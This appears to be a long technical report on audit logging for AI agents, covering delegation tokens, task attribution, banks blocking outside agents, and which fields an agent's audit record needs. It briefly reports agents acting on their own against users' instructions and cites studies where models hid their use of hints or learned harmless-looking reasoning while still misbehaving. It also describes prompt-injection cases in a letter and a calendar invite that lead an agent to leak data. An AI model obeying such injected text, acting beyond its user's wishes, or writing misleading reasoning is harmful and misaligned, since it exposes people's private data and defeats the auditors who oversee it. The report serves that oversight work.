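If a fault in an agent's instructions affects 1% of its tasks, a random sample of 300 tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one affected task. If misuse occurs in one case in 10,000, a random sample of 300 cases has a 3% chance of including any. Staff misuse is mostly rare, because each person has private reasons. An agent's mistakes often share a cause, so once a reviewer finds one, searching for the same pattern should turn up the others.

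The warning email that worked on staff won't work the same way on an agent, which has no job to lose and may start its next task with no record of the warning unless someone changes its instructions. In the example of the two charts, removing the punishment raises the employee's best expected gain from 1/3 to 3/4, even if the hospital then uses its best inspection strategy. Punishment still matters for the people who set the agent up and the company that sells it, because they can lose contracts and pay fines. But the hospital needs other ways to do what the email did for staff, such as withdrawing one of the agent's permissions, removing a tool, or switching the agent off until someone has found the cause.

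Monitoring also has to catch an agent's misuse sooner. The warned employees received their email the same night, which was soon enough for people who open a few charts an hour but would be far too late for an agent. Simple checks, such as whether the patient is the one in the order, therefore belong at the enforcement point, where they can stop a request before it succeeds. Reviewers can then concentrate on accesses that the rules allowed but that may not have been necessary for the task. They will get through many more of these if the log groups an agent's requests by the delegation behind them, so they can read one task from start to finish instead of twenty entries scattered among millions.

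## Telling an agent's actions from those of the person it acts for

An auditor can follow an agent's task from start to finish only if the log shows which entries the agent made. Suppose Dr. Lee at the fictional hospital looks at a patient's lab results, then hands the insurance paperwork to an agent that works under Dr. Lee's login. The chart system's log might look like this:

| Time | User | Patient | Action |
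|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | dr.lee | 305 | View lab results |
| 14:12 | dr.lee | 305 | View psychiatric notes |

Suppose Dr. Lee opens a patient's lab results and an AI agent working for Dr. Lee opens the psychiatric notes. The chart system takes the user's name from the session, and both requests come through Dr. Lee's session, so the log lists Dr. Lee for both. If the patient complains, Dr. Lee can't prove that the agent opened the notes. A doctor who did open them could also falsely blame the agent.

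Speed and network address may also help distinguish an agent from Dr. Lee, since an agent may open five documents a second or connect from a server instead of a ward computer. But an agent that works inside Dr. Lee's own browser has the same network address as Dr. Lee. Agents that operate a screen directly also bypass the access controls on services' programming interfaces, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards.

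### Three ways to log an agent in

The hospital could let the agent borrow Dr. Lee's login, put all its agents on one service account, or give each agent its own identity and record whose authority it has. Here is what an auditor could conclude about the psychiatric notes in each case:

| Arrangement | User in the log | What the auditor can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | dr.lee | Someone or something with Dr. Lee's login opened the notes | Whether it was Dr. Lee |
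| Shared service account | insurance-agents | Software opened the notes | Which agent, and for whom |
| Own identity with delegated authority | insurance-agent-17, for dr.lee | This agent opened the notes while working for Dr. Lee | Whether Dr. Lee wanted it to |

With the shared account, the log at least shows that Dr. Lee didn't open the notes in person. But if the hospital's 200 agents share that account, all 8,000 tasks they do each day appear under one name.

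The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that BNY, a large American bank, had dozens of agents it called "digital employees", with their own company logins and human managers. Some fixed weaknesses in code and others checked payment instructions. A separate login lets an auditor tell the agent's work from everyone else's and know which manager to call, but it doesn't show who asked for a particular task. South notes that an agent may also alternate between working independently and on someone's behalf, so its name alone doesn't show whose authority it was using.

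Securities regulators in the European Union have required investment firms to identify the software they trade with since 2018. When a firm reports a trade, it must identify who in the firm made the investment decision and who was responsible for executing it. If an algorithm did either, the firm enters a code for the algorithm instead of a person's details. Under Regulation 2017/590, the code must be unique to that set of program code or trading strategy, and the firm can't reuse it for another.

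Separating the decision from the execution would also suit a hospital, where a doctor orders a drug and an agent sends the request to the insurer. But the trading rules require a single responsible party in each field, so if a trader accepts an algorithm's suggestion, they can't both be recorded as the decision-maker. An AI agent also needs a more specific identifier than a trading program does, because its behavior can change when a supplier updates the model, even if the hospital hasn't changed its own code.

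### Naming the doctor and the agent in one token

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a standard way to identify both the agent and the person it acts for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) distinguishes two ways for one party to use another's rights. In *impersonation*, the agent is "indistinguishable" from the doctor to any service that receives its token. In *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can detect that it is acting for the doctor.

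Suppose the insurance agent starts a sub-agent to search the patient's chart. With token exchange, this could work as follows:

1. Dr. Lee logs in, and the hospital's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, creates one for Dr. Lee.
2. The insurance agent sends the server Dr. Lee's token, called the subject token, along with a token for itself, called the actor token.
3. The server checks both and issues a new token that names Dr. Lee as the user and the insurance agent as the actor.
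4. The sub-agent receives this token from the insurance agent and exchanges it in the same way, adding its own actor token.

The sub-agent now has a token with these contents, slightly shortened:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://charts.hospital.example",
  "exp": 1796480100,
  "sub": "dr.lee",
  "act": {
    "sub": "chart-search-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "insurance-agent-17"
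    }
  }
}
```

The top lines give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since 1970 (here 14:15 UTC on 5 December 2026). The top-level "sub" is the user. The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, and each claim nested inside it identifies an earlier one. An auditor reads the chain from the inside out. Here, the insurance agent was working for Dr. Lee and passed the work to the chart-search agent, which is now asking for the chart.

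If a program sends only the subject token, the server can issue only an impersonation token under the IETF standard, not a delegation token. The sub-agent's request would then appear under Dr. Lee's name, as in the log at the start of this section. A separate claim, "may_act", names a party that is allowed to act for the user, so the server can check before the exchange that Dr. Lee's token permits the insurance agent to do so.

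If the server signed the token, and nobody has stolen its signing key, the token is good evidence that the server accepted this chain of identities. It doesn't prove that the chart-search agent sent the request, because anyone who copies an ordinary bearer token can use it until it expires. (The standard leaves it to each installation to decide whether to require signatures, or proof that the sender is the token's rightful holder.)

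The "act" claims contain only identities, so they don't show what Dr. Lee asked for or how much of Dr. Lee's authority the insurance agent meant to pass on. The token also has room for only one user. South points out that no widely used protocol supports an agent working for a team whose members have different permissions.

### What disappears when a service ignores the claim

A token can name everyone in the chain and still leave a poor log, because each service chooses which parts to keep:

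| What the chart system logs | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| The user only | Dr. Lee opened the notes |
| The user and the current actor | The chart-search agent opened them for Dr. Lee |
| The whole chain | The chart-search agent opened them for Dr. Lee, at the insurance agent's request |

Under the standard, services decide on access using only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are informational, so requests still succeed when a service drops the nested claims. If the insurance agent's name is missing from the sub-agent's token, the hospital may not notice until an auditor needs the name. A service following the standard also can't refuse a request on the grounds that an agent it distrusts appeared earlier in the chain.

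The chain can also end at a connecting program, such as the server that the Model Context Protocol puts between the agent and the tool. According to South, the protocol hadn't fully standardized how that server should log in to the tool on the agent's behalf, and many organizations built their own solutions. If the server uses its own service account, the chart system logs only the server's name, not Dr. Lee's or the agents'.

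Token exchange doesn't link the tokens' lifetimes either. If Dr. Lee cancels the first token, the sub-agent's token may keep working unless the hospital has arranged for cancellations to carry over. An auditor could then find an access that had a valid token and a complete chain but took place after Dr. Lee had withdrawn the authority.

Several engineers have proposed additions. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, argue that the standard lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain. They define six versions, which differ in how much of the chain a service can see. A hospital may have good reason to hide part of it from an insurer, which doesn't need the name of every program in the hospital. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way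 to describe delegated actors across several kinds of token, including what type of entity each actor is. An auditor could then tell an AI agent from an ordinary program without guessing from its name. Both proposals are drafts, which lapse after six months unless renewed.

In the meantime, a hospital can have the authorization server keep a copy of each chain it issues and have the chart system log the token's serial number. The auditor can then use that number to look up the chain, even if the chart system's entry names only Dr. Lee.

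### One log, two possible stories

An auditor who knows which agent acted, and for whom, may still not know which task the action belonged to, for example if Dr. Lee gave the same agent two jobs on the same afternoon. Mishra and Sharad (2026) proved in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary logs can't identify the task in general, even when the organization also keeps *traces*, which are records that link a request to the further requests it set off.

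They illustrate the problem with an agent that has two tasks and uses three office programs: Drive for files, Slack for messages and Confluence for internal web pages. The log has six events in two traces:

| Event | Action | Trace | Task, if each trace is one task | Task, if documents and messages are separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A | X | X |
| 2 | Read messages in Slack | B | Y | Y |
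| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A | X | X |
| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | B | Y | X |
| 5 | Post a message in Slack | B | Y | Y |
| 6 | Write a file in Drive | A | X | X |

The last column differs from the paper because the example doesn't work as printed. Mishra and Sharad's alternative puts the Drive events in one task and everything else in the other. Trace A contains all three Drive events and nothing else, so this split is the same as grouping by trace. The last column groups the Confluence page with the files, which makes the two splits different.

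The two stories now differ about event 4, although the log is identical in both. Suppose the Confluence page was confidential. If each trace is one task, the task that posted to Slack had also read the page, and someone should check whether the message revealed its contents. If documents and messages are separate tasks, the task that posted the message never opened the page.

The general proof is short. Let E be the set of events and S the events that belonged to task X, with the rest belonging to task Y. Let F be the function that turns what happened into what the log and traces show. They show the events, their details and the links between them, but have no field for S. So for any other set S′,

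F(E, links, details, S) = (E, links, details) = F(E, links, details, S′)

With six events and at least one event in each task, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 possible choices of S, and all of them produce this log.

The proof depends mostly on the assumption that nothing in an event's details shows which task it belonged to. In practice, the details often contain clues. If Dr. Lee gave the agent one task for patient 305 and another for patient 412, the patient number usually shows which task an access was for. This clue fails when both tasks concern the same patient, or when the agent opened the wrong patient's chart, which is the case an auditor most wants to catch. The theorem rules out certainty, but an informed guess may still be right most of the time.

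Better analysis software can't recover a fact that nobody recorded. A hospital can make the proof's assumption false by starting a separate agent with its own identity for each task. The agent's name then identifies the task, as long as the agent doesn't start other agents.

### Why a session number is not enough

Mishra and Sharad set four requirements for a log that can show everything an agent did under a given delegation:

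- Every event has a lasting delegation number.
- The log records authority separately from cause. One task may set off many unconnected traces, and one trace may contain work for several tasks.
- When an agent passes on part of a delegation, the log links the new delegation to the original, so an auditor can search for both together.
- Different systems describe actions in the same basic terms, such as read, write, share and invoke. Otherwise an auditor has to know that one program's "addMember" and another's "createLink" both mean sharing.

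Many systems already assign a session number each time a program connects, but these numbers alone aren't enough to trace an agent's actions. Suppose the insurance agent reads half of the patient's chart in session 51 and crashes. It restarts in session 52, then starts the chart-search agent, which opens session 88 on another server. An auditor who searches for session 51 finds only what the insurance agent read before the crash. Even with all three numbers, the auditor couldn't tell that session 52 led to session 88, or that the chart-search agent had less authority than the agent that started it.

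Copying a delegation number into every log isn't enough to tell an agent's actions from a person's. If an agent can write the number itself, it can attach its actions to somebody else's task. If the number is missing, the auditor needs a way to tell whether a person was working directly or the logging failed.

Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. It issues the delegation number, links it to a logged-in user, and marks an event as "unbound" or "unknown" if the number is missing. The gateway sits where an enforcement point would, but it records requests without blocking them.

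The design depends on agents' requests passing through the gateway and on nobody having taken control of it. If an agent uses a tool outside the gateway, the auditor can at best notice that entries expected from that tool are missing. The gateway also doesn't check whether the user intended a request. If hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to open psychiatric notes, the log correctly records that access under Dr. Lee's delegation, although Dr. Lee never wanted it. A dishonest user could also split one large task into many small ones so that no single delegation looks alarming, but all of them would carry the same user's name, and a burst of short delegations would itself look odd.

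### How much the evaluation shows

Mishra and Sharad tested the alternatives in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. They ran three kinds of task 3,000 times each: parallel work in several systems, work shared among several agents, and work with many retries. Between 60% and 80% of events had a trace number.

Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a task's events for parallel work and 4% for work with retries. A typical parallel task had broken into 35 unconnected pieces, and a typical task with retries into 55. For work shared among agents, the median was 100%, but only because the simulation happened to keep each of those tasks in one trace.

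Grouping events that happened close together in time recovered a median of 100% of a task's events in all three cases. This result is much weaker than it sounds, because the measure does not account for events from other tasks that end up in the same group. A method that put the entire log into one group would also score 100%.

The gateway's perfect score follows from the simulation's design, because the gateway both labelled the events and supplied the correct answers. The score covers only events that passed through the gateway, which the researchers set at 80% of the total. They chose settings that would stress the older methods, so the percentages are poor estimates of what a real hospital would see.

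The overhead measurements are more useful. In a small test with real tool calls and about 70,000 events, the extra fields increased the average log entry from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. The researchers also counted the steps needed to write typical searches, and found 6 to 14 without the delegation number and 1 to 3 with it. They did this count themselves and didn't time any auditors. Both researchers work for Splunk, a part of Cisco that sells log analysis software. Even so, adding a few hundred bytes per entry is worthwhile if auditors otherwise couldn't tell which task an access belonged to.

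### When a customer's agent logs in to the bank

A hospital can decide how its own agents log in, but a bank has less control over agents that belong to its customers. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on 13 October 2026 that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. Dimon called such access "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson said the bank refuses third-party agents that it detects using customers' credentials, but supports data sharing that customers authorize through open banking providers, which connect apps to bank accounts.

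*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that both banks also limit agents' access, and that Bank of America will keep its limits while it works out who is liable for a payment an AI authorized. As with other borrowed logins, if a customer disputes a transfer, the bank's log shows the customer's own login whether the customer made the transfer, asked an agent to make it, or knew nothing about it.

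Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that large US banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts, and that these agents generally had the customer's permission and password. Unnamed sources said some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify these detections, and Morgan Stanley told Axios it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

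Mills's sources also said that many banks can't tell whether the user is directing an agent's activity. This makes the reports of disobedient agents hard to assess. A transfer that a customer requested and forgot about would look the same to the bank as one the agent made on its own.

The banks also stand to lose money if agents work as intended. Customers of JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo earn nothing on about $1.6 trillion of their deposits, according to a Financial Times figure given in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). An agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays 3% or more. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined profit after tax, according to 张's *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了*, a Chinese report on the restrictions. PYMNTS adds that JPMorgan's own tool, Smart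 Cash, automatically moves clients' money between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products.

Even so, a bank that can't tell a customer from a program has a real security problem, and the Chinese report describes regulators as privately supportive of the restrictions. The banks' motives will be easier to judge once an agent can identify itself and prove what the customer authorized. If a bank still refuses to let an agent move $500 between a customer's own accounts with the customer's permission, the more likely explanation is that the bank is protecting its deposits.

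Some of the pieces for that test exist. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Customers have to approve trades, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can connect to users' financial accounts. Meta is working with the customer service company Sierra on a protocol called Poppy, which would let a personal agent identify itself and get the customer's permission. Dimon said that JPMorgan was building tools too, and one of Prasad's co-authors on the token proposal works at the bank.

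### A staff command or a fault?

In prisons, it may be unclear whether anyone gave a command at all. In June 2013 all the cell doors in a maximum-security wing of a Miami jail opened at once, and prisoners attacked a man, who jumped from an upper floor to escape. Wired reported in August that officials had blamed a computer glitch, but that surveillance video raised the possibility that somebody had opened the doors deliberately. The control system had a "group release" function that could open all the doors together.

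To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs separate records from the control panel and the doors. The panel should record which account was logged in and which button was pressed, and each door's controller should record the signal it received. If the doors opened without a matching command from the panel, a fault or an intruder becomes more likely. If there was a command, the investigator still has to establish who was at the panel, which is difficult if officers share a login.

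An AI agent with access to the same panel would be another possible source of a command. If it worked under an officer's login, its command would look exactly like the officer pressing the button. A jail that gives an agent any control over doors should therefore give it a separate identity from the first day, even if the agent can only recommend an action and an officer has to confirm it. The log can then show the recommendation and the confirmation as two events.

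### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST has proposed to show how existing login and authorization standards can work for agents. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorization, and how to keep a tamper-proof record of the agent's actions and intent. NIST accepted comments until 2 April. It plans to build examples in its laboratory from commercial products, including some that use OAuth, the family of standards that includes token exchange, and to publish a practical guide.

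The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which describes a conference talk that one of the paper's authors is scheduled to give on 10 November. The description still called the laboratory project "planned". The concept paper limits the initial work to agents inside an organization, where the organization can see and control what they do. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for a possible later stage, so the first results won't cover how JPMorgan could recognize a customer's agent.

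## What an agent's audit record needs to contain

NIST hasn't yet published its practical guide to agent identity, so a hospital that runs agents today has to decide for itself what to record about them. If a patient complains in March about a request an agent sent for Dr. Lee in December, the auditor has to find out which agent sent it, what it was for, why the system allowed it and where the patient's data went. By March the hospital may have changed the agent's model, its instructions and Dr. Lee's permissions, so the record has to preserve them as they were in December.

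### The fields

| Field | Audit question it answers |
|---|---|
| User, agent instance and delegation | Who acted, and on whose authority? |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | What exactly was running? |
| Permissions in force and the rule that decided | Was the action permitted at that moment, and why? |
| Task reference | What was the action for? |
| Exact request and result | What did the agent ask for, and what did it get? |
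| Data read and where they went | Which information left the hospital? |
| Approvals and what the approver saw | Who agreed, and to what? |
| Refusals and errors | What did the agent try and fail to do? |
| Time, sequence and integrity proof | Is the record complete and unaltered? |

The first field holds three separate identifiers, and many organizations can't fill it in. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

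The record needs to include the agent's version, because an update can change its behavior. It also needs the version of each tool. A model chooses a tool by reading a description of what it does, and that description can stop matching the tool's code after a change. With all the versions on file, the hospital can rerun the task under the same conditions, though a language model may act differently the second time.

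An agent's permissions can change while it works, for example when a doctor approves an extra step. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a separate entry for every grant, approval, narrowing, withdrawal and expiry, so that an auditor can replay the entries to find what the agent was permitted to do at any moment. Two of the paper's sample entries, which share a trace number, show why this is useful. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, and in the other, a user's approval first adds permission to write to the calendar at 10:02. The two were probably meant as unrelated illustrations, but an auditor who found them in a real log should ask how the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before it had permission.

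The task reference should point to the doctor's earlier order and include the full instruction, since there may be no other record of what the doctor asked for.

An agent's audit record needs enough detail to show what each request asked for and what it returned. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but leaves out the query and the data it returned. The paper separately measures the share of actions that have an entry and the share of required fields that each entry contains. If a log has an entry for all 20 of an agent's calls but each entry has only three of six required fields, the first figure is 100% and the second is 50%.

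Recording where data went is harder. The log can list the documents an agent had read by the time it wrote a draft, but it can't show which of them influenced the draft. The list still gives the auditor an upper limit on what the draft could reveal.

An entry that reads "approved by dr.lee" has the opposite weakness of proving too little. Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature shows that a key holder approved something, but not that they understood what would follow. The hospital should therefore keep a copy of the screen Dr. Lee saw and record how long Dr. Lee spent on it.

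Failed attempts can change the meaning of a successful one. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a rule blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contained only the final email, it would look like a routine message.

The last field needs more than a clock time and a hash chain. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) adds a field for whether the system wrote the entry before or after the action. An entry written afterwards may describe a payment accurately, but it doesn't prove that the payment was checked before the money left. For high-risk systems, Sharif wants every action that changes something outside the agent to have two linked entries, first one for the decision to allow it and then one for the outcome.

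### Dr. Lee's request, filled in

Suppose Dr. Lee asks the agent at 14:00 on 5 December 2026 to get an arthritis drug approved for patient 305. The facts that stay the same throughout the task go into one opening entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | dr.lee, logged in at 13:48 with a password and a pass |
| Agent instance | insurance-agent-17, started for this task only |
| Delegation | D-5521, issued at 14:00; the agent may not pass it on |
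| Versions | Model build of 18 November; instructions, version 31; chart reader 2.3; draft tool 1.4; portal tool 5.0 |
| Permissions | Read chart 305 except psychiatric notes; at most 20 documents; one request to the patient's insurer, after a doctor approves it; expires at 14:15 |
| Task | Order 2290, an arthritis drug for patient 305, signed by Dr. Lee at 13:55; Dr. Lee's instruction in full |

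Each action then gets its own entry, linked to the opening one by the delegation number. (The table combines the entries written before and after each action, and leaves out the hash codes.)

| No. | Time | Request | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:04 | List the documents in chart 305 | Allowed, rule 2 | 46 titles |
| 2 | 14:00:07 | Read a specialist's letter, chart 305 | Allowed, rule 2 | Document 8812, version 1 |
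| 3 | 14:00:09 | Read lab results, chart 305 | Allowed, rule 2 | Document 9034, version 2 |
| 4 | 14:00:12 | Read psychiatric notes, chart 305 | Refused, rule 5 | Nothing released |
| 5 | 14:00:40 | Save a draft request | Allowed, rule 3 | Draft 1; documents read so far: 8812, 9034 |
| 6 | 14:06:15 | Ask Dr. Lee to approve draft 1 | Approved after 70 seconds | Copy of the screen |
| 7 | 14:06:17 | Send draft 1 and document 9034 to the insurer | Allowed, rule 6 | Insurer's receipt 77120 |
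| 8 | 14:06:18 | End the task | – | Count of entries; final hash code sent to the compliance office |

The results list document numbers and versions instead of the documents' contents. This is enough if the chart system keeps old versions, because an auditor can then retrieve exactly what the agent read.

The agent writes none of these entries. The hospital's enforcement point writes most of them, the approval screen supplies entry 6, and the insurer supplies the receipt number in entry 7. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, the agent and each outside service all keep separate records with a shared number. An auditor could then compare the hospital's entry for the request with the insurer's. They acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened on its side.

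### The agent opens a second patient's chart

If the agent instead tried in entry 3 to read patient 412's lab results and attach them to the request, the enforcement point would refuse to release them under the permissions above, and the refusal would be easy to find.

But suppose the hospital had given the agent the clinic staff's role, which covers every patient in the clinic. The enforcement point would allow the request, and the fields would look like this:

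| Field | Entry after the change | Reveals the error? |
|---|---|---|
| User, agent instance, delegation | Unchanged | No |
| Versions | Unchanged | No |
| Permissions and rule | Allowed: clinic staff may read clinic charts | No |
| Task reference | Order for patient 305 | Only when compared with the request |
| Request and result | Lab results, chart 412 | Yes, when compared with the order |
| Data read and where they went | Patient 412's results went to patient 305's insurer | Yes, and it shows who received them |
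| Approval | The screen listed "lab results, 2 December" | Only if the screen gave the patient's number |
| Refusals and errors | None for this step | No |
| Time, sequence and integrity proof | Valid | No |

Most of the record looks perfect, and the clearest evidence of a problem comes from comparing the patient in the order with the patient in the request. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, an auditor can't decide whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are. Here the rule is that both patients must be the same, so an auditor can't check it from a log without patient numbers. A hospital should therefore write down the rules it wants to check before it chooses which fields to log.

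The search is simple if every entry has the delegation number. Mishra and Sharad propose a standard query that lists every record an agent touched under one delegation. For D-5521 it would return charts 305 and 412, and without reading any of the documents, an auditor could tell that the agent had touched one more chart than the delegation allowed.

None of these fields shows why the agent opened chart 412. It may have confused two patients with the same surname, or followed an instruction hidden in the specialist's letter. An auditor can use the document number in entry 2 to find the letter and check it for hidden instructions. To find out whether the agent confused the patients, the auditor might want to read what it wrote to itself before it made the request.

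### What the current proposals require

The four proposals discussed here have different purposes. *Auditable Agents* is a position paper about what makes an audit possible. Surapani and colleagues' paper reviews research and includes a list of log fields. The other two are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF.

Both drafts are individual submissions, and neither is an adopted standard. Sharif's is labelled as intended for the standards track, which reflects Sharif's aim rather than an IETF decision. It is due to expire on 19 February 2027. The first version of Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft had an expiry date of 19 November 2026, and its field names are placeholders. Neither draft justifies a supplier in advertising its agent logs as "IETF-compliant".

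| | Nian and colleagues | Surapani and colleagues | Sharif | Kuehlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User the agent acts for | Required | Required | No field | In the sample entries |
| Model version | Not specified | Not in the list of log fields | Optional; agent version required | Not in the sample entries |
| Record the agent opened | Enough detail to reconstruct the action | Inputs, with sensitive parts removed | Hash of the request only | Samples name only the service and operation |
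| Rule that decided | Enough detail to check the rule | Required | Optional | Samples give permissions, not the rule |
| What the approver saw | Approval recorded, but not the screen | Approval status only | Optional hash | Dialogue with the user |
| Protection against tampering | Required, in graded levels | Required | Hash chain required, signature optional | Optional signatures and outside log |

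Sharif's draft is the most precise of the four and the easiest for a programmer to implement, with twelve mandatory fields and a complete example. Its omissions are also the easiest to see. In the example, an agent sends £500, which takes 1.2 seconds and produces six log entries. An auditor can learn from them that the agent checked a sanctions list first and that a separate gateway wrote the log, but not who received the money or whose it was. The payment details appear only as a hash, and the format has no field for the customer. If Dr. Lee's hospital used this format without additions, the second patient's chart would appear in the log only as a 64-character hash. An auditor could hash the request the agent should have made and find that it didn't match, but wouldn't know which patient to notify.

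Kuehlewind and Birkholz handle authority better by separating what the user said, what the agent did, who delegated what, and how permissions changed. However, their sample action names the calendar service and the operation but not the calendar entry, so a record like it would also leave out chart 412.

Surapani and colleagues' list comes closest to the record above. They follow one example through to its log entry. A user asks an agent to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a hidden instruction to email the user's salary to an outside address. The agent tries to look up the salary and then to send it. The enforcement point refuses both because the user delegated only reading the calendar. It then logs the request, the rule and the fact that the request originated in an untrusted invitation. The user can review the refusal and overrule it once, so the log is useful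 before anything has gone wrong.

Nian and colleagues say an auditor must be able to reconstruct actions, see retries and approvals, check rules, trace responsibility, and trust that nobody altered the evidence. They rated eleven earlier systems and papers against these five conditions and found that none met all five and only two offered any protection against tampering. These ratings are their own judgments, and they gave their own framework a full score.

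The evidence about existing agents is less direct. A scan of six well-known open-source projects produced 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan covered security weaknesses and didn't test whether anyone could reconstruct what the agents had done. A project with such weaknesses probably has poor logs too, but that is an inference.

A gateway that checked each tool call and wrote a signed, hash-chained entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a small delay next to the seconds a model takes to respond. It stopped all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. In a hospital processing 160,000 documents a day, with one call per document, that error rate would mean 1,920 wrongly flagged calls a day for someone to deal with.

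The same researchers built the scanner and the gateway, and they say they haven't yet done a complete audit of a working system. Their rules are also limited to those a program can check, such as "only the patient in the order". A program can't check "only documents the insurer needs", so a person has to judge whether the agent should have read old psychiatric notes.

### Should the record include the agent's reasoning?

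The main disagreement is whether to record everything the model read and wrote, or only its actions and authority. The prompt is what goes into the model, including the user's instruction and the documents the agent has opened. The reasoning trace is text that many models write for themselves before they answer or act.

Mishra and Sharad's format records which agent did what to which record and under whose delegation, but not the agent's intent. The audit record stays small, contains little patient data and doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

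The argument for recording prompts is that an agent's behavior depends on them. An auditor who suspects that a document contained hidden instructions needs to see the text the model received. Because the hospital's software assembles the prompt, it can also log that text without relying on the agent to report it.

Reasoning traces are less reliable evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes experiments in which researchers planted a hint to the answer in a question, and models often used the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also cites findings that models may keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

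Agents have similar problems. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites research showing that an agent's plans and stated reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that had no effect on the outcome. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found, more specifically, that the agents it studied carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. If the same is true of hospital agents, the reasons an agent writes before a line such as "I will open chart 412" are a poor guide to why it opened the chart, even though the line itself is a good guide to what it did next.

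A good result doesn't make the trace reliable. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines grade-school math, where each step can be checked, and argues that if correct answers often come with invalid steps, a trace isn't straightforward evidence of how a model reached its answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls audits based on traces "unsound" if the traces don't reflect the model's actual computation.

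However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also reports findings that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper has to write down the real working, and a model with a hard problem may have to do the same. But choosing which chart to open is easy, so an agent may not need written reasoning to do it.

An explanation that the agent gives afterwards is probably less reliable than its reasoning trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models don't acknowledge how their own reasoning influenced their outputs. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites one study in which internal traces seemed more faithful than the text that users see. A hospital that wants a record of an agent's reasoning should therefore keep the original trace, if the developer provides it, rather than a summary written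 for the user.

If a supplier trains its next model to avoid whatever alarms the hospital's auditors, the model's reasoning traces may look more harmless without its actions improving. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* describes an earlier experiment in which models trained while their reasoning was monitored learned to write harmless-looking traces while still misbehaving.

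An auditor should treat a reasoning trace like any other statement by the agent, as a lead to check against the log. If the agent wrote "chart 305 has no recent lab results, so I'll use 412", the auditor knows what to look for, but a trace without such a sentence proves nothing. Dr. Lee's instruction belongs in the main record, while the reasoning can go in the agent's separate file, which the hospital deletes sooner. The hospital can rebuild most of the prompt from the document numbers, so it doesn't need another copy of the chart.

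### What it costs to store

Storage is cheap enough that it shouldn't decide the argument. Take the hospital's 8,000 agent tasks a day, every day of the year, and assume that:

- each task has 25 log entries of 2,000 bytes, the top of the range Sharif gives for entries with optional fields
- the model writes 2,000 bytes of reasoning for each entry
- the agent reads 20 documents per task, each with 20,000 bytes of text

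One more detail makes a large difference. A model typically retains nothing between calls, so the agent's software sends it the whole conversation again at each step. If the log keeps every prompt in full, it stores the first document 20 times, the second 19 times, and so on. For n documents of d bytes each, the total is

d × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

With 20 documents of 20,000 bytes, that comes to 4.2 million bytes per task, compared with 400,000 if the log stores each document once.

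| What the hospital keeps | Per task | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and authority | 50 KB | 146 GB |
| Reasoning traces | 50 KB | 146 GB |
| Text of the documents, stored once per task | 400 KB | 1.2 TB |
| Every prompt in full | 4.2 MB | 12.3 TB |

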